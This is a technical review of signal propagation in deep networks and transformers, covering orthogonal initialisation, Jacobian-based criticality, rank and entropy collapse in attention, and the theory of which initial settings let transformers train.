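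Delta-Orthogonal initialisation prevents the signal from blurring across positions at the start of training by putting a random orthogonal matrix at the centre of each kernel and zeros everywhere else. Each layer therefore processes each position separately at first, but training can then change the zeros.

Xiao and colleagues found that a 4,000-layer tanh network trained much faster on MNIST with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian weights of equal variance. The Gaussian network was still below 60% accuracy after 90,000 steps, or about 60 epochs (passes through the training images). The orthogonal network passed 60% after one epoch and reached 95% after about seven. With Delta-Orthogonal weights, they trained a 10,000-layer network without residual connections or normalisation to a test accuracy of 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Networks with 1,250 layers needed about as many epochs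 as networks with 10,000.

Xiao and colleagues found that the extra depth did not improve test accuracy, which levelled off somewhere between tens and hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10, well above the 10,000-layer network, but it also processed the images at a higher resolution, so depth was not the only difference. With orthogonal kernels that did blur, test accuracy fell as depth increased, even though the networks fitted their training images perfectly. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples, probably improve what a network learns as well as making it trainable.

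### From the whole spectrum back to an average

Most modern transformers use residual connections and normalisation, and theorists usually analyse them with a cruder measure than the full set of singular values. Doshi, He and Gromov (2021), in *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, defined the averaged partial Jacobian norm, or APJN. For pre-activations $z$ at layers $l_0$ and $l$, it is

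$$\mathcal{J}^{l_0,l} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{\partial z^l_j}{\partial z^{l_0}_i}\right)^2\right],$$

where $N_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and the average is over random initial weights. If all layers have the same width, this is the average squared singular value of the Jacobian between the two layers. It measures how much squared gradients grow or shrink but not how evenly, so it equals 1 for the product of three matrices in the table above.

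Doshi and colleagues call a network critical if the APJN stays finite or changes only as a power of depth. They proved that very wide networks with full-strength residual connections and layer normalisation inside each branch are critical for every choice of weight and bias variance. Normalisation gives each branch an input of standard size, so each layer adds about the same amount to the variance of the residual stream, which grows in proportion to $l$. But normalisation also divides by the size of the stream, so the branch's contribution to the squared Jacobian falls like $1/l$. The growth factor at layer $l$ is therefore about $1 + \zeta/l$ for some constant $\zeta$, and

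$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}\left(1+\frac{\zeta}{l}\right) \sim L^{\zeta}.$$

Doubling the depth multiplies the squared gradients by $2^\zeta$, whereas in a chaotic plain network it would square the growth factor.

In their experiments, 50-layer networks of this kind could be trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, across the whole range of initial variances. They also trained 100-block versions of MLP-Mixer, an image model that uses MLPs in place of attention. With full-strength residual connections, these models trained well from various initial settings, but at half strength they trained well only close to the critical line.

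### Transformers without normalisation

Some recent designs replace layer normalisation with a fixed S-shaped curve applied to each entry. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) uses $\tanh(\alpha x)$ and Derf uses the very similar $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha x)$, where $\alpha$ is a learned number. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports that Derf can outperform normalisation layers.

*Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) extends the APJN to transformers to find how this replacement affects gradients. The calculation assumes that every token attends equally to all the others, that all token vectors have the same length, and that every pair of token vectors is equally similar.

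Pre-norm transformers come out critical. From the last block $B$ back to block $b$, squared gradients grow by about $(B/b)^\zeta$, with

$$\zeta = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{21}^2}{\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_{21}^2 + \sigma_{OV}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{21}$ sets the combined scale of the two MLP weight matrices, and $\sigma_{OV}$ sets the combined scale of attention's value and output matrices. The exponent can't exceed 1, so no choice of initial weights makes the growth steep.

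Without normalisation, gradients behave as in the tanh residual networks that Yang and Schoenholz studied, because each branch's contribution falls like $1/\sqrt{b}$ rather than $1/b$. Squared gradients then grow by about $e^{(\sqrt{B}-\sqrt{b})/\sqrt{\lambda}}$, where $\lambda$ depends on $\alpha$ and on the initial weights. Alekseev, like Doshi and colleagues, calls this growth subcritical; it is faster than any power of depth but slower than ordinary exponential growth. With the standard initial weights of Alekseev's test model, the formulas give growth by a factor of about 6 for pre-norm and about 60 for Derf with $\alpha = 1$ between block 128 and block 8.

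Alekseev checked the theory on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In the middle and deep blocks of a 128-block model, the calculated APJN was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured value. Agreement was worse in the early blocks, where some pairs of real tokens are much more similar than others, and when the attention weights were large.

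Alekseev trained the models on CIFAR-100 image classification. The pre-norm models learned at about the same rate at every depth tested. The Derf models learned more slowly as depth increased and eventually failed, and a larger $\alpha$ made them fail at a smaller depth. In 12-block models, Alekseev also multiplied the initial scale of the MLP, value and output weights by up to four. The pre-norm models remained stable, but the Derf models with a large $\alpha$ did not.

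Lower learning rates and longer warm-up both helped Derf at large $\alpha$. In a companion post, *Normalization-free transformers are subcritical*, a DyT model without warm-up diverged, while one with three epochs of warm-up trained slightly faster than one with ten. Making $\alpha$ very small is only a partial solution, because the branches then change the stream too little and learning slows down. Derf models starting from $\alpha = 0.1$ converged much more slowly.

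These results agree with the direction of the theory's predictions, but they also show that factors other than gradient growth affect learning. In the 12-block models, Derf with $\alpha$ of about 0.9 had roughly the same gradient growth as pre-norm in the deeper layers, but Derf learned more slowly than pre-norm even at $\alpha = 0.8$. Alekseev ran each configuration once, usually for 10 to 20 epochs, when full training can take hundreds. This is enough to find large instabilities but not to rank the finished models. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* found that Derf had a higher training loss than models with normalisation and still performed better, so a design with worse signal propagation can produce a better model after training.

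### Whether large models need isometry

If isometry were necessary, large language models should have it at least at the start of training. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested this by computing exact Jacobians for each layer of three such models. They summarised the spread of singular values by the effective rank, which for a 4,096-dimensional stream is 4,096 if all singular values are equal and close to 1 if one dominates.

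The effective rank of the whole OLMo 3 7B model was about 326 at random initialisation and about 42 at the end of pretraining. It was about 7 in the trained Llama 3.1 8B. The calculation kept only 512 directions when multiplying the layers together, so the true figure for the untrained model could be higher. It also fed each layer one token at a time, which leaves out how tokens influence each other. Even so, OLMo was not fully isometric at initialisation and was much further from isometry after training. Some of that move away from isometry is probably useful, since predicting the next token requires ignoring many differences between inputs.

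Isometry therefore seems to be one of several ways to make deep networks trainable, rather than a necessary condition. Residual connections achieve part of the same effect without orthogonal weights. If a branch is small compared with the stream, the layer's Jacobian is close to the identity, so its singular values are close to 1. Fernando and Guitchounts found that almost every layer of untrained OLMo was close to the identity. Small deviations still accumulate over 32 layers, but evidently not enough to prevent training. The strongest evidence for full isometry comes from plain networks with hundreds or thousands of layers, and few large models resemble those.

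The spread of singular values matters more in transformers without residual connections, which are more prone to rank collapse. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) trains such models because their activations have fewer extreme values and are easier to store at low precision. It uses orthogonal initialisation as one part of the training method, and reports that very deep versions are still a challenge. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) instead changes the attention mechanism so that transformers can train stably without residual connections.

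More even singular values might also help standard transformers that can already train without them. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) describes a way to set initial weights that lowers an upper bound on the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of attention's Jacobian, and reports better results on image and language tasks. The method does not control the ratio itself, so these gains are only indirect evidence that a narrower spread helps.

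## How attention makes token representations converge

Attention tends to make the token representations in a sequence more alike, because it averages them, and averages vary less than the values that go into them. If this goes as far as rank collapse, where the representations become identical, it is impossible to recover from the last layer which word was in which position.

### Attention on its own

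Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers, with no residual connections and no MLPs. Stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix, and subtract from every row the one vector that leaves the smallest remainder. Let $r_l$ be the size of the remainder after layer $l$. It is zero when all tokens are identical. With $H$ heads and keys of length $d_k$, the theorem states that after $L$ layers

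$$r_L \le \left(\frac{4\beta H}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} r_0^{\,3^L}.$$

Here $\beta$ is an upper limit, across all heads and layers, on the size of a head's combined query-key matrix times the size of its combined value-output matrix. The convergence is "doubly exponential" because the exponent $3^L$ grows exponentially with depth.

The formula comes from applying a single-layer bound repeatedly. With $c = 4\beta H/\sqrt{d_k}$, that bound is $r_{l+1} \le c\,r_l^3$. Setting $s = \sqrt{c}\,r$ gives $s_{l+1} \le s_l^3$. If $s$ starts at 0.9, the bound falls to 0.73, 0.39, 0.06 and 0.0002 over four layers. If $s$ starts above 1, the bound grows, so it doesn't guarantee collapse. Dong and colleagues found in experiments that collapse is common well outside the range the theorem covers.

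The cube appears because attention computes its weights from the tokens. Averaging with fixed weights would only multiply the differences by a constant at each layer. Two tokens get different outputs only if they weight the sequence differently. Raising all of one token's scores equally doesn't change its softmax weights, and a score pattern that all tokens share gives them all the same average. The weights therefore differ between tokens only through the product of a difference between queries and a difference between keys, which is proportional to $r^2$. Applying these weight differences to values that differ by about $r$ gives output differences proportional to $r^3$.

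The smallest example has two tokens, each a single number, $r$ and $-r$, with queries, keys and values all equal to the tokens. The first token's score is $r^2$ for itself and $-r^2$ for the other, so its new value is $r\tanh(r^2)$, or about $r^3$ when $r$ is small. If it starts at 0.5, it is 0.12 after one layer, 0.0018 after two and 0.000000006 after three. If every layer used the first layer's attention weights, it would be 0.007 after three.

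Dong and colleagues compared this with three early language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, before and after training. They ran each model on 32 excerpts from Wikipedia biographies and measured the remainder relative to the size of the whole representation. Without residual connections, the token representations converged rapidly in all three models, whether trained or not. However, the trained weights had been learned with residual connections in place. As Dong and colleagues point out, removing those connections also gives the MLPs inputs unlike any they received in training.

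### How residual connections help

The output of an attention-only network with residual connections is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either goes through one of the heads or skips the layer. By the theorem, long paths collapse, but short paths pass through few heads, and one path skips every layer and carries the input through unchanged.

To see which paths matter in practice, Dong and colleagues trained small six-layer transformers to memorise random labels, sort letters, and find the points on the outer boundary of a set. They then made predictions using only paths of a given length. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while the longest did little better than guessing. This fits the theory, although a path that is useless alone could still contribute when combined with others.

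For networks with residual connections, Dong and colleagues proved only that some settings of the weights avoid collapse at any depth. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so attention has no effect. They left open how much difference between tokens survives with more useful weights.

They also concluded that MLPs slow collapse, because a steeper MLP raises the upper bound, but a higher upper bound does not show that tokens stay further apart. A wide ReLU MLP with random weights and no biases makes tokens more alike, just as it does with separate inputs. Any separating effect would have to come from different activation functions, biases or training.

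### Why collapse stops attention from learning

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that if tokens converge until they all have the same value vector, the gradients for the queries and keys are exactly zero. The query and key matrices affect the output only through the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so changing the attention weights doesn't change the output.

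Short of complete collapse, the gradients depend on the token similarity $\rho$. For $n$ Gaussian tokens of fixed average size, all equally similar to each other, Noci and colleagues found that the squared derivative of attention's output is proportional to

$$(1-\rho)^2 \ \text{ for the query weights}, \qquad 1+\rho(n-1) \ \text{ for the value weights}.$$

As $\rho$ rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the expression for the queries falls by a factor of 8,100, while the expression for the values grows. The gradient can therefore still travel back through the network and the value matrices can still learn, but the network loses the ability to learn where to attend.

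The calculation assumes uniform attention, in which every token gives every other token equal weight. Attention is nearly uniform at standard initialisation, where the scores are small. Noci and colleagues showed that the assumption becomes exact as the key dimension grows, and their simulations with realistic key dimensions agreed well with the formulas. Agreement was worse for larger inputs, which make the scores larger and the attention less even.

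They also tracked token similarity as post-norm transformers learned to translate German into English. Deeper models started with more similar token representations and had more trouble separating them.

*Force without transmission* (2026) found a related problem in networks of 9 to 11 million parameters that collapsed because a residual connection was weakened. A loss term designed to separate the tokens produced a large corrective gradient, but almost none of it reached the attention weights in the blocks that completed the collapse.

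### Ten layers of collapse, worked out

How quickly similarity rises depends on the strength of the attention branch relative to the residual stream. A simple numerical example, based on the assumptions of Noci and colleagues, has uniform attention, a very long sequence, random value matrices that preserve the average length of a vector, and no MLP. Every token starts with length 1, and every pair of tokens has similarity $\rho = 0.1$.

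One can split each token into a part that all tokens share, with squared length $\rho$, and a part of its own, with squared length $1-\rho$. Averaging over many tokens keeps the shared part and cancels the rest. Attention therefore gives every token the same vector, with squared length $\rho$, which the random value matrix has turned in a new direction. Adding it to the stream doubles the squared length of the shared part and leaves each token's own part alone:

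$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

In a post-norm transformer, layer normalisation then rescales the two parts equally, so the ratio still doubles at every layer. It starts at 0.11 and reaches 114 after ten layers, which corresponds to $\rho = 0.99$.

Now make the skip branch $\sqrt{L}$ times stronger than the attention branch, where $L$ is the total number of layers. Each layer adds only $1/L$ as much to the shared part, so the ratio grows by a factor of $1 + 1/L$. Over the whole network, it grows by

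$$\left(1+\frac{1}{L}\right)^{L} \approx e \approx 2.7,$$

however deep the network is. With 60 layers, $\rho$ ends at only 0.23. Noci and colleagues proved the general version of this result. With branches of constant strength, the similarity approaches 1 as depth increases, but with branches scaled by $1/\sqrt{L}$ it approaches a limit that depends on the input.

Pre-norm falls between these two cases. Attention acts on a normalised copy of the stream, so it adds a shared vector of squared length $\rho$, which is at most 1. The squared length of each token's own part stays at 0.9, while that of the whole stream eventually grows by almost 1 per layer. The gap $1-\rho$ is the ratio of the first squared length to the second, so it shrinks roughly as 1/depth.

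| Layers passed | Post-norm, equal branches | Post-norm, skip $\sqrt{60}$ times stronger | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 60 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.98 |

By the tenth layer, the squared derivative for the queries has fallen to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value in the post-norm network with equal branches, and to about a fortieth in the pre-norm network. With the stronger skip branch, it is still 73% of its initial value after all 60 layers.

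The scaling has to use the total depth $L$. If each layer $l$ instead scaled its branch by $1/\sqrt{l}$, the growth factors would multiply to $L+1$ and the tokens would still converge, but slowly. The growing residual stream in pre-norm has a similar effect, and Noci and colleagues saw slower convergence with pre-norm in simulations of random transformers.

They then trained six-layer translation models using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A post-norm model scored 31.4 BLEU. Removing normalisation and scaling the branches by $1/\sqrt{L}$ raised the score to 32.8. Also multiplying the attention scores by 8.5, to bring the query gradients up to the size of the value gradients, raised it to 35.7, slightly above the 35.4 of a post-norm model trained with Adam. Most of the gain came from balancing the gradients rather than from keeping the tokens apart, as one would expect in such shallow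 models. In their best trained model, token similarity did not rise much during training, even though the branch strengths were learnable and increased.

### Masks and layer normalisation

Dong and colleagues' theorem requires every token to be able to attend to every other, but most language models use a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) treats masks as networks of one-way links and proves that collapse still happens if one token can influence all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. A causal mask meets this condition because every later token can attend to the first.

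Without residual connections, MLPs or normalisation, and with weights that stay bounded, they showed that the differences between tokens after $t$ layers are at most

$$C\,(1-\epsilon^{R})^{t/R}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $\epsilon$ is a lower limit on the attention weight of every permitted link, and $R$ is the number of layers it takes the central token to reach all the others. This convergence is exponential, which is slower than doubly exponential, but it holds for far more designs.

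Local attention makes $R$ larger. For example, if each token attends only to itself and the one before it, the first of 128 tokens needs 127 layers to influence the last. Focused attention makes $\epsilon$ smaller. Both slow the convergence of token representations, but attention that is too focused leads to entropy collapse, where each token attends to only a few others.

Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation plays no role in collapse. Wu and colleagues showed that its effect depends on the value matrices. If these matrices only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still converge exponentially for a broad class of inputs. With other value matrices, tokens can stay apart indefinitely.

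Their example has two tokens in two dimensions and a causal mask, so the first token attends only to itself, and the second gives equal weight to both. The value matrix sends $(a, b)$ to $(a, wa+b)$. With $w = 2$, suppose the first token is at $(0, 1)$ and the second at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The value matrix leaves the first token unchanged. To update the second, attention averages the two tokens to get $(-0.25, 0.07)$, which the value matrix sends to $(-0.25, -0.43)$. This points in the second token's original direction but is half as long. Layer normalisation restores the length, so the same thing happens at the next layer. Without normalisation, the second token would shrink until the first dominated the average.

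Wu and colleagues proved that, with suitable weights, token representations can form stable patterns of any rank from one to the maximum, and do not collapse completely for a range of inputs. They constructed these weights by hand, so the proof does not show that training finds them. In simulations, tokens reached these patterns from only a fairly small range of starting positions.

They also ran versions of BERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. With attention alone, the differences between tokens shrank exponentially under every mask, though more slowly under local ones. Adding only layer normalisation to a randomly initialised model kept the differences well above zero. They measured the absolute size of the differences, which also falls when all the vectors get shorter, so part of the contrast may come from normalisation keeping the vectors long. Pretrained models also kept their differences,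 helped by layer normalisation, residual connections and MLPs together.

### High rank and high similarity together

Tokens can have high cosine similarity and still form a full-rank matrix. In the worked example, the matrix can keep full rank even when the average similarity is 0.99, because each token's own part becomes small compared with the shared part but never disappears. Wu and colleagues found that tokens in pretrained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT models kept full rank while growing more similar with depth.

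*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) examines which parts of a transformer can restore rank. It proves that, apart from special cases, layer normalisation does not change the number of independent directions among the differences between tokens. This is compatible with the results of Wu and colleagues, because tokens can approach a limit of lower rank even if every layer preserves rank. Normalisation might therefore affect that limit without changing the rank at any one layer.

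Cirrincione also argues that residual connections generally raise the rank when it is too low, so the MLP isn't needed for that, and that the MLP's essential role is to create nonlinear features that attention can't produce efficiently. Dong and colleagues had already called residual connections crucial and described the effect of MLPs as "less drastic", so the change in emphasis is smaller than Cirrincione suggests.

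The theorem about residual connections also has a gap. It covers "almost every" input of less than maximal rank, meaning all but a set of zero volume in the space of all inputs. But the inputs of less than maximal rank already form a set of zero volume, so the theorem would hold even if every one of them were an exception. Inputs whose tokens are all identical are a clear exception. Attention gives each token the same output, and adding this to the stream leaves them identical. An MLP can't separate them either, since it applies the same function to each. Residual connections are therefore better at preventing collapse than at reversing it, and the proof is not a test of trained models.

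Compressing attention matrices can have opposite effects on rank in random and trained transformers. In a small experiment in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, Kalvakolanu (2026) compressed the matrices of several models by keeping only the strongest eighth of their directions. In a random eight-layer transformer, this slowed collapse, raising the effective rank of the final tokens from 17 to 40. In pretrained GPT-2, it lowered the effective rank at layer 8 from 4.2 to 3.6 and raised token similarity from 0.61 to 0.69. Kalvakolanu attributes the difference to compression removing mostly noise from random matrices but useful directions from trained ones. The pretrained tests used only a few sentences and models of up to 355 million parameters.

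### Longer contexts

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) showed in *Mind the Gap* that increasing the number of tokens $T$ can have a similar effect to increasing depth, driving tokens together even in a single attention layer. They call this "rank collapse in width", where width means context length.

They looked at the singular values of a random attention matrix acting on tokens that are orthogonal to each other. Each row of the matrix sums to one, so if every token has the same vector, attention returns that vector unchanged. The direction in which all tokens are equal therefore has a singular value close to 1, however long the context. In every other direction, the random weights largely cancel, and the singular values shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. With 10,000 tokens, they are a tenth as large as with 100.

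Nait Saada and colleagues measure collapse by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. They proved that the stable rank of the matrix of dot products between output tokens approaches 1 as the context length $T$ grows. They describe this as the tokens converging to a single point, which overstates the result for orthogonal inputs. The shared direction carries about $T$ times as much variance as any other, but there are about $T$ others, so together they carry a comparable amount. If the attention scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1, for example, the cosine similarity between two outputs is about 0.37, regardless of context length.

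Tokens that already have something in common do converge. If their similarity is 0.1 and the attention weights have the same distribution as before, one layer raises it to about 0.88 with 100 tokens and to 0.998 with 10,000. Averaging preserves what the tokens share and cancels their individual parts, more completely in a longer sequence. In a network made only of attention, even orthogonal tokens therefore collapse by the second layer if the context is long enough. Noci and colleagues built the same averaging into their calculation by assuming uniform attention.

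The proposed remedy is to subtract $1/T$ from every attention weight, which removes the plain average and leaves only what is specific to each token. Nait Saada and colleagues proved that the stable rank then grows in proportion to $T$. They point out that the remedy fails when attention is exactly uniform, because nothing is left after the subtraction. Standard initialisation can produce nearly uniform attention.

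The theorems cover random weights and contexts with no more tokens than the token vectors have dimensions. Many current models have far longer contexts. Nait Saada and colleagues also report both kinds of collapse in BERT-family models, and say the remedy helped in designs with layer normalisation and residual connections.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Another way to study convergence is to treat tokens as particles that attract each other, with depth playing the part of time. Layer normalisation keeps each token on the surface of a sphere, and each attention layer moves it a small step. In the simplest version, with all the weight matrices equal to the identity, token $x_i$ moves according to

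$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\!\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}\, x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}\right).$$

The expression in brackets is attention's weighted average, and $P_i$ removes the part that would move the token off the sphere. $\beta$ controls how strongly the average is weighted towards nearby tokens. Nearby tokens attract each other most, so clusters form and tighten. If $\beta$ is large, these clusters can stay separate for a long time before they merge.

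Borjan Geshkovski, Cyril Letrouit, Yury Polyanskiy and Philippe Rigollet developed this approach in 2023. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the four proved that tokens converge exponentially to a common point when the value matrix is the identity and every token can attend to every other. The proof assumes the same weights at every layer, whereas a real transformer's weights differ from layer to layer.

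Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, removed that restriction by drawing new random weights for every layer and head. They proved that tokens can still cluster. This is possible because all the tokens pass through the same random matrices, so the random updates they receive are related.

Koubbi and colleagues split each attention update into its average over possible weights and a random remainder. If every step has size $\eta$, the averages add up in proportion to $\eta L$ over $L$ layers. The random parts point in different directions at each layer, so they add up only in proportion to $\eta\sqrt{L/H}$, where $H$ is the number of heads. For ordinary Gaussian weights with mean zero, the average part vanishes. Steps of size $1/\sqrt{L}$ then keep the total movement roughly constant as depth grows, the same scaling Noci and colleagues found. Koubbi and colleagues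 also work out how the number of dimensions, context length and attention strength together determine how much the tokens cluster.

These results describe a transformer at initialisation, without MLPs, in the limit of small steps. Koubbi and colleagues acknowledge that training creates dependencies between layers, which breaks their main assumption. They still suggest that the results support approximating trained transformers with models that have the same weights at every layer. The theorems don't establish this, and testing it would require measurements on trained models.

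### Why a model can lose facts in the middle of a prompt

The particle view has also produced an explanation for the "lost-in-the-middle" effect in trained language models. When a prompt contains one relevant fact among many distractors, models tend to answer more accurately if the fact is near the beginning or the end.

*Kinetic Theory for Transformers and the Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomenon* (Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi, 2026) derives this U-shaped curve from a simple causal model. Each token is a point on a circle and moves towards the tokens before it. A positional weighting makes recent tokens pull harder than distant ones. After some time, the position of the last token gives the model's answer. The paper calculates how likely this answer is to match a chosen earlier token.

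An earlier token can influence the last one directly or through the tokens in between. Positional weighting makes the direct influence strongest for recent tokens. Indirect influence is strongest for the earliest tokens, because many later tokens can pass it on. The tokens just after them also have few others to attend to, so they give each one a large share of their attention. Tokens in the middle benefit less from either route. Duerinckx and colleagues proved that, for random prompts and a limited amount of processing, the curve of total influence against position has exactly one minimum.

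A mean-field description does not capture the effect. As the number of tokens $N$ goes to infinity, the influence of any single token on the last one vanishes, so that token's position makes no difference. The U-shape appears only in corrections of size $1/N$.

Those corrections are small. In a long prompt, the toy model's accuracy is close to chance at every position, with only a slight U-shaped variation. Trained language models often retrieve the fact correctly and can show large differences between positions. Their learned attention can pick out a relevant token, which the toy model cannot do. Duerinckx and colleagues compared the shape of their curve with published measurements but did not test the mechanism inside a trained model. One could test it by changing the positional weighting in a trained transformer and checking whether the least favourable position moves as the theory predicts.

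## Predicting which initial settings let a transformer train

Attention makes token representations more alike, while an MLP with large enough weights can push them apart. The balance between these two effects partly determines whether a deep transformer can train. In *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024) calculated this balance for random weights and tested whether it predicts the outcome of training.

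### Reducing a sequence to two numbers

A sequence of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ squared lengths and dot products. Cowsik and colleagues reduce these to two by assuming that every token has the same squared length $q$ and every pair of tokens has the same dot product $p$. Without a mask, random attention treats all tokens alike, so tokens that start in this symmetric arrangement stay in it on average. In a simulation that started with two groups of tokens, the distinction between the groups faded with depth.

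Attention receives normalised tokens with similarity $\rho = p/q$. If its scores have standard deviation $\sigma_A$, the squared length of each output, as a fraction of the input's, is

$$\frac{1+(n-1)\,\rho\, e^{-\sigma_A^2(1-\rho)}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-\sigma_A^2(1-\rho)}} .$$

The dot product between two different outputs follows the same formula with $\rho\,\sigma_A^2$ in place of $\sigma_A^2$. For 256 tokens with $\rho = 0.1$ and $\sigma_A = 1$, the two values are 0.109 and 0.104, so the outputs are short and almost parallel, with a similarity of 0.96. Adding them to the residual stream makes its tokens more alike, but by much less.

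Cowsik and colleagues derived this formula by averaging the numerator and denominator of softmax separately. This approximation works when attention is spread across many tokens but becomes unreliable when one token dominates.

For the MLP they used the recursions that Poole and colleagues derived for fully connected networks. They then combined the two steps, multiplying each branch by a strength $\alpha$ and the stream by $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ so that the stream does not grow indefinitely. In simulations of 16-layer transformers with 64-dimensional tokens, token lengths and similarities closely matched the calculation. With $\alpha$ at about 0.35 and tanh MLPs, tokens collapsed to one direction when the scale of the MLP weights, $\sigma_w$, was below about 2. With larger weights, they settled at a fixed angle to each other.

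### Two exponents and four phases

When tokens are nearly identical, each layer multiplies the gap $1-\rho$ between them by $e^{\lambda_a}$, where $\lambda_a$ is the angle exponent. If $\lambda_a = -0.1$, about 20% of the gap remains after 16 layers and 0.005% after 100. If $\lambda_a$ is positive, the tokens separate, as inputs do in a chaotic fully connected network. At $\lambda_a = 0$ the gap still shrinks, but only in proportion to one over the depth.

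The squared size of the whole network's Jacobian changes with depth $L$ as $e^{\lambda_g L}$, where $\lambda_g$ is the gradient exponent. Gradients vanish if $\lambda_g$ is negative and explode if it is positive.

In a fully connected network, a single number, $\chi$, determines both whether inputs converge and whether gradients vanish. A transformer needs two numbers, an angle exponent and a gradient exponent, because attention averages away the differences between tokens but passes on any change that all tokens share. The angle exponent depends only on the differences, while the gradient exponent also depends on the shared changes.

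Each of the two exponents can be positive or negative, which gives four possible phases. In the settings that Cowsik and colleagues mapped, increasing $\sigma_w$ makes gradients explode before it makes tokens separate, so at intermediate values gradients explode while tokens still converge. Tokens would separate while gradients vanish only if this order were reversed.

The two boundaries meet as $\alpha$ approaches zero, where the residual stream passes through each layer almost unchanged. Cowsik and colleagues think this explains why scaling branches by $1/\sqrt{L}$ works. Stronger branches can also make $\lambda_a$ zero if $\sigma_w$ is raised until the MLP's separating effect cancels attention's averaging, but this alone does not make $\lambda_g$ zero.

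### The Food-101 test

To test whether the exponents predict training, Cowsik and colleagues trained 16-layer transformers on Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 kinds of food. Each network split an image into 64 patches and represented each patch as a 64-dimensional token. They varied $\alpha$ up to 0.95 and $\sigma_w$ from 0.2 to 4, trained every network for 15 epochs with Adam at a single learning rate, and measured the loss on test images.

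The lowest loss reached at a given value of either exponent rose as that exponent moved away from zero in either direction. Having only one exponent at zero was not enough, since some of those networks still did badly. Cowsik and colleagues then multiplied the absolute value of each exponent by a weight, took the larger result and added a constant. With suitable weights and constant, this closely fitted the final loss, up to a ceiling of 4.6, the loss from guessing uniformly among the 101 classes.

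They concluded that having both exponents at zero is "necessary and sufficient" for low test loss, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. In a figure caption, they claim only that the exponents "lower bound" the final loss. They also chose the weights and the constant to fit the same runs, so the formula describes those runs but has not yet predicted new ones. The theory did succeed in predicting the region where the best networks would be.

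The case $\alpha = 0$ also shows that the condition, taken literally, can't be sufficient. Both exponents are exactly zero there, but the attention and MLP branches have no effect. The network classifies an image from one special token, which receives information about the patches only through attention, so without attention its accuracy can't exceed chance. The sweep covered only positive values of $\alpha$.

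It is hard to judge whether the condition is necessary from one depth, one width and one learning rate, because a network that failed might have trained with a lower learning rate. The theory also requires the residual stream to be scaled down slightly at each layer before the branch is added. Standard pre-norm transformers don't do this, so their streams keep growing and never reach the fixed point at which Cowsik and colleagues calculated the exponents. Doshi and colleagues found that gradients in similar networks without attention change only as a power of depth, whatever the weight variance. If the same holds with attention, the exponential growth rate of the gradients would be close to zero for both good and bad settings.

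Causal masks break the symmetry assumption because early tokens can attend to fewer others. Cowsik and colleagues therefore measured both exponents numerically in random causal transformers. The boundaries at which gradients begin to explode and tokens begin to separate both moved towards smaller weights and weaker branches, but gradients still began to explode before tokens began to separate. The theory's general pattern still holds, but the exponents for a language model have to be measured.

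### When a few tokens take all the attention

Giorlandino and Goldt work in the limit of very long sequences, which avoids averaging the two parts of softmax separately. This lets them describe entropy collapse at initialisation, in which large random scores make each token attend to a few others chosen by chance. Entropy collapse can also develop during training.

Their calculation uses the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. In this model, a system has very many possible states with random energies, and the probability of each state has the same mathematical form as a softmax weight. As the system cools, the probability goes from being spread over many states to being concentrated on a few. Making a row of random attention scores larger has the same effect on its softmax weights.

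To find where attention freezes, write the standard deviation of the scores as $\beta\sqrt{\log T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, and suppose that the tokens are orthogonal and of standard size ($q=1$, $p=0$). The denominator of softmax adds up $e^{a}$ over all the scores $a$. Higher scores contribute more each, but fewer tokens have them, and the total contribution peaks at scores near $\beta^2\log T$. However, the highest of $T$ Gaussian scores is only about $\sqrt{2}\,\beta\log T$. If $\beta$ is below $\sqrt2$, the peak lies within the range of actual scores and a great many tokens share the attention. If $\beta$ is above $\sqrt2$, no token reaches the peak, and the few with the highest scores dominate. For other token lengths and similarities, the critical value is

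$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}} .$$

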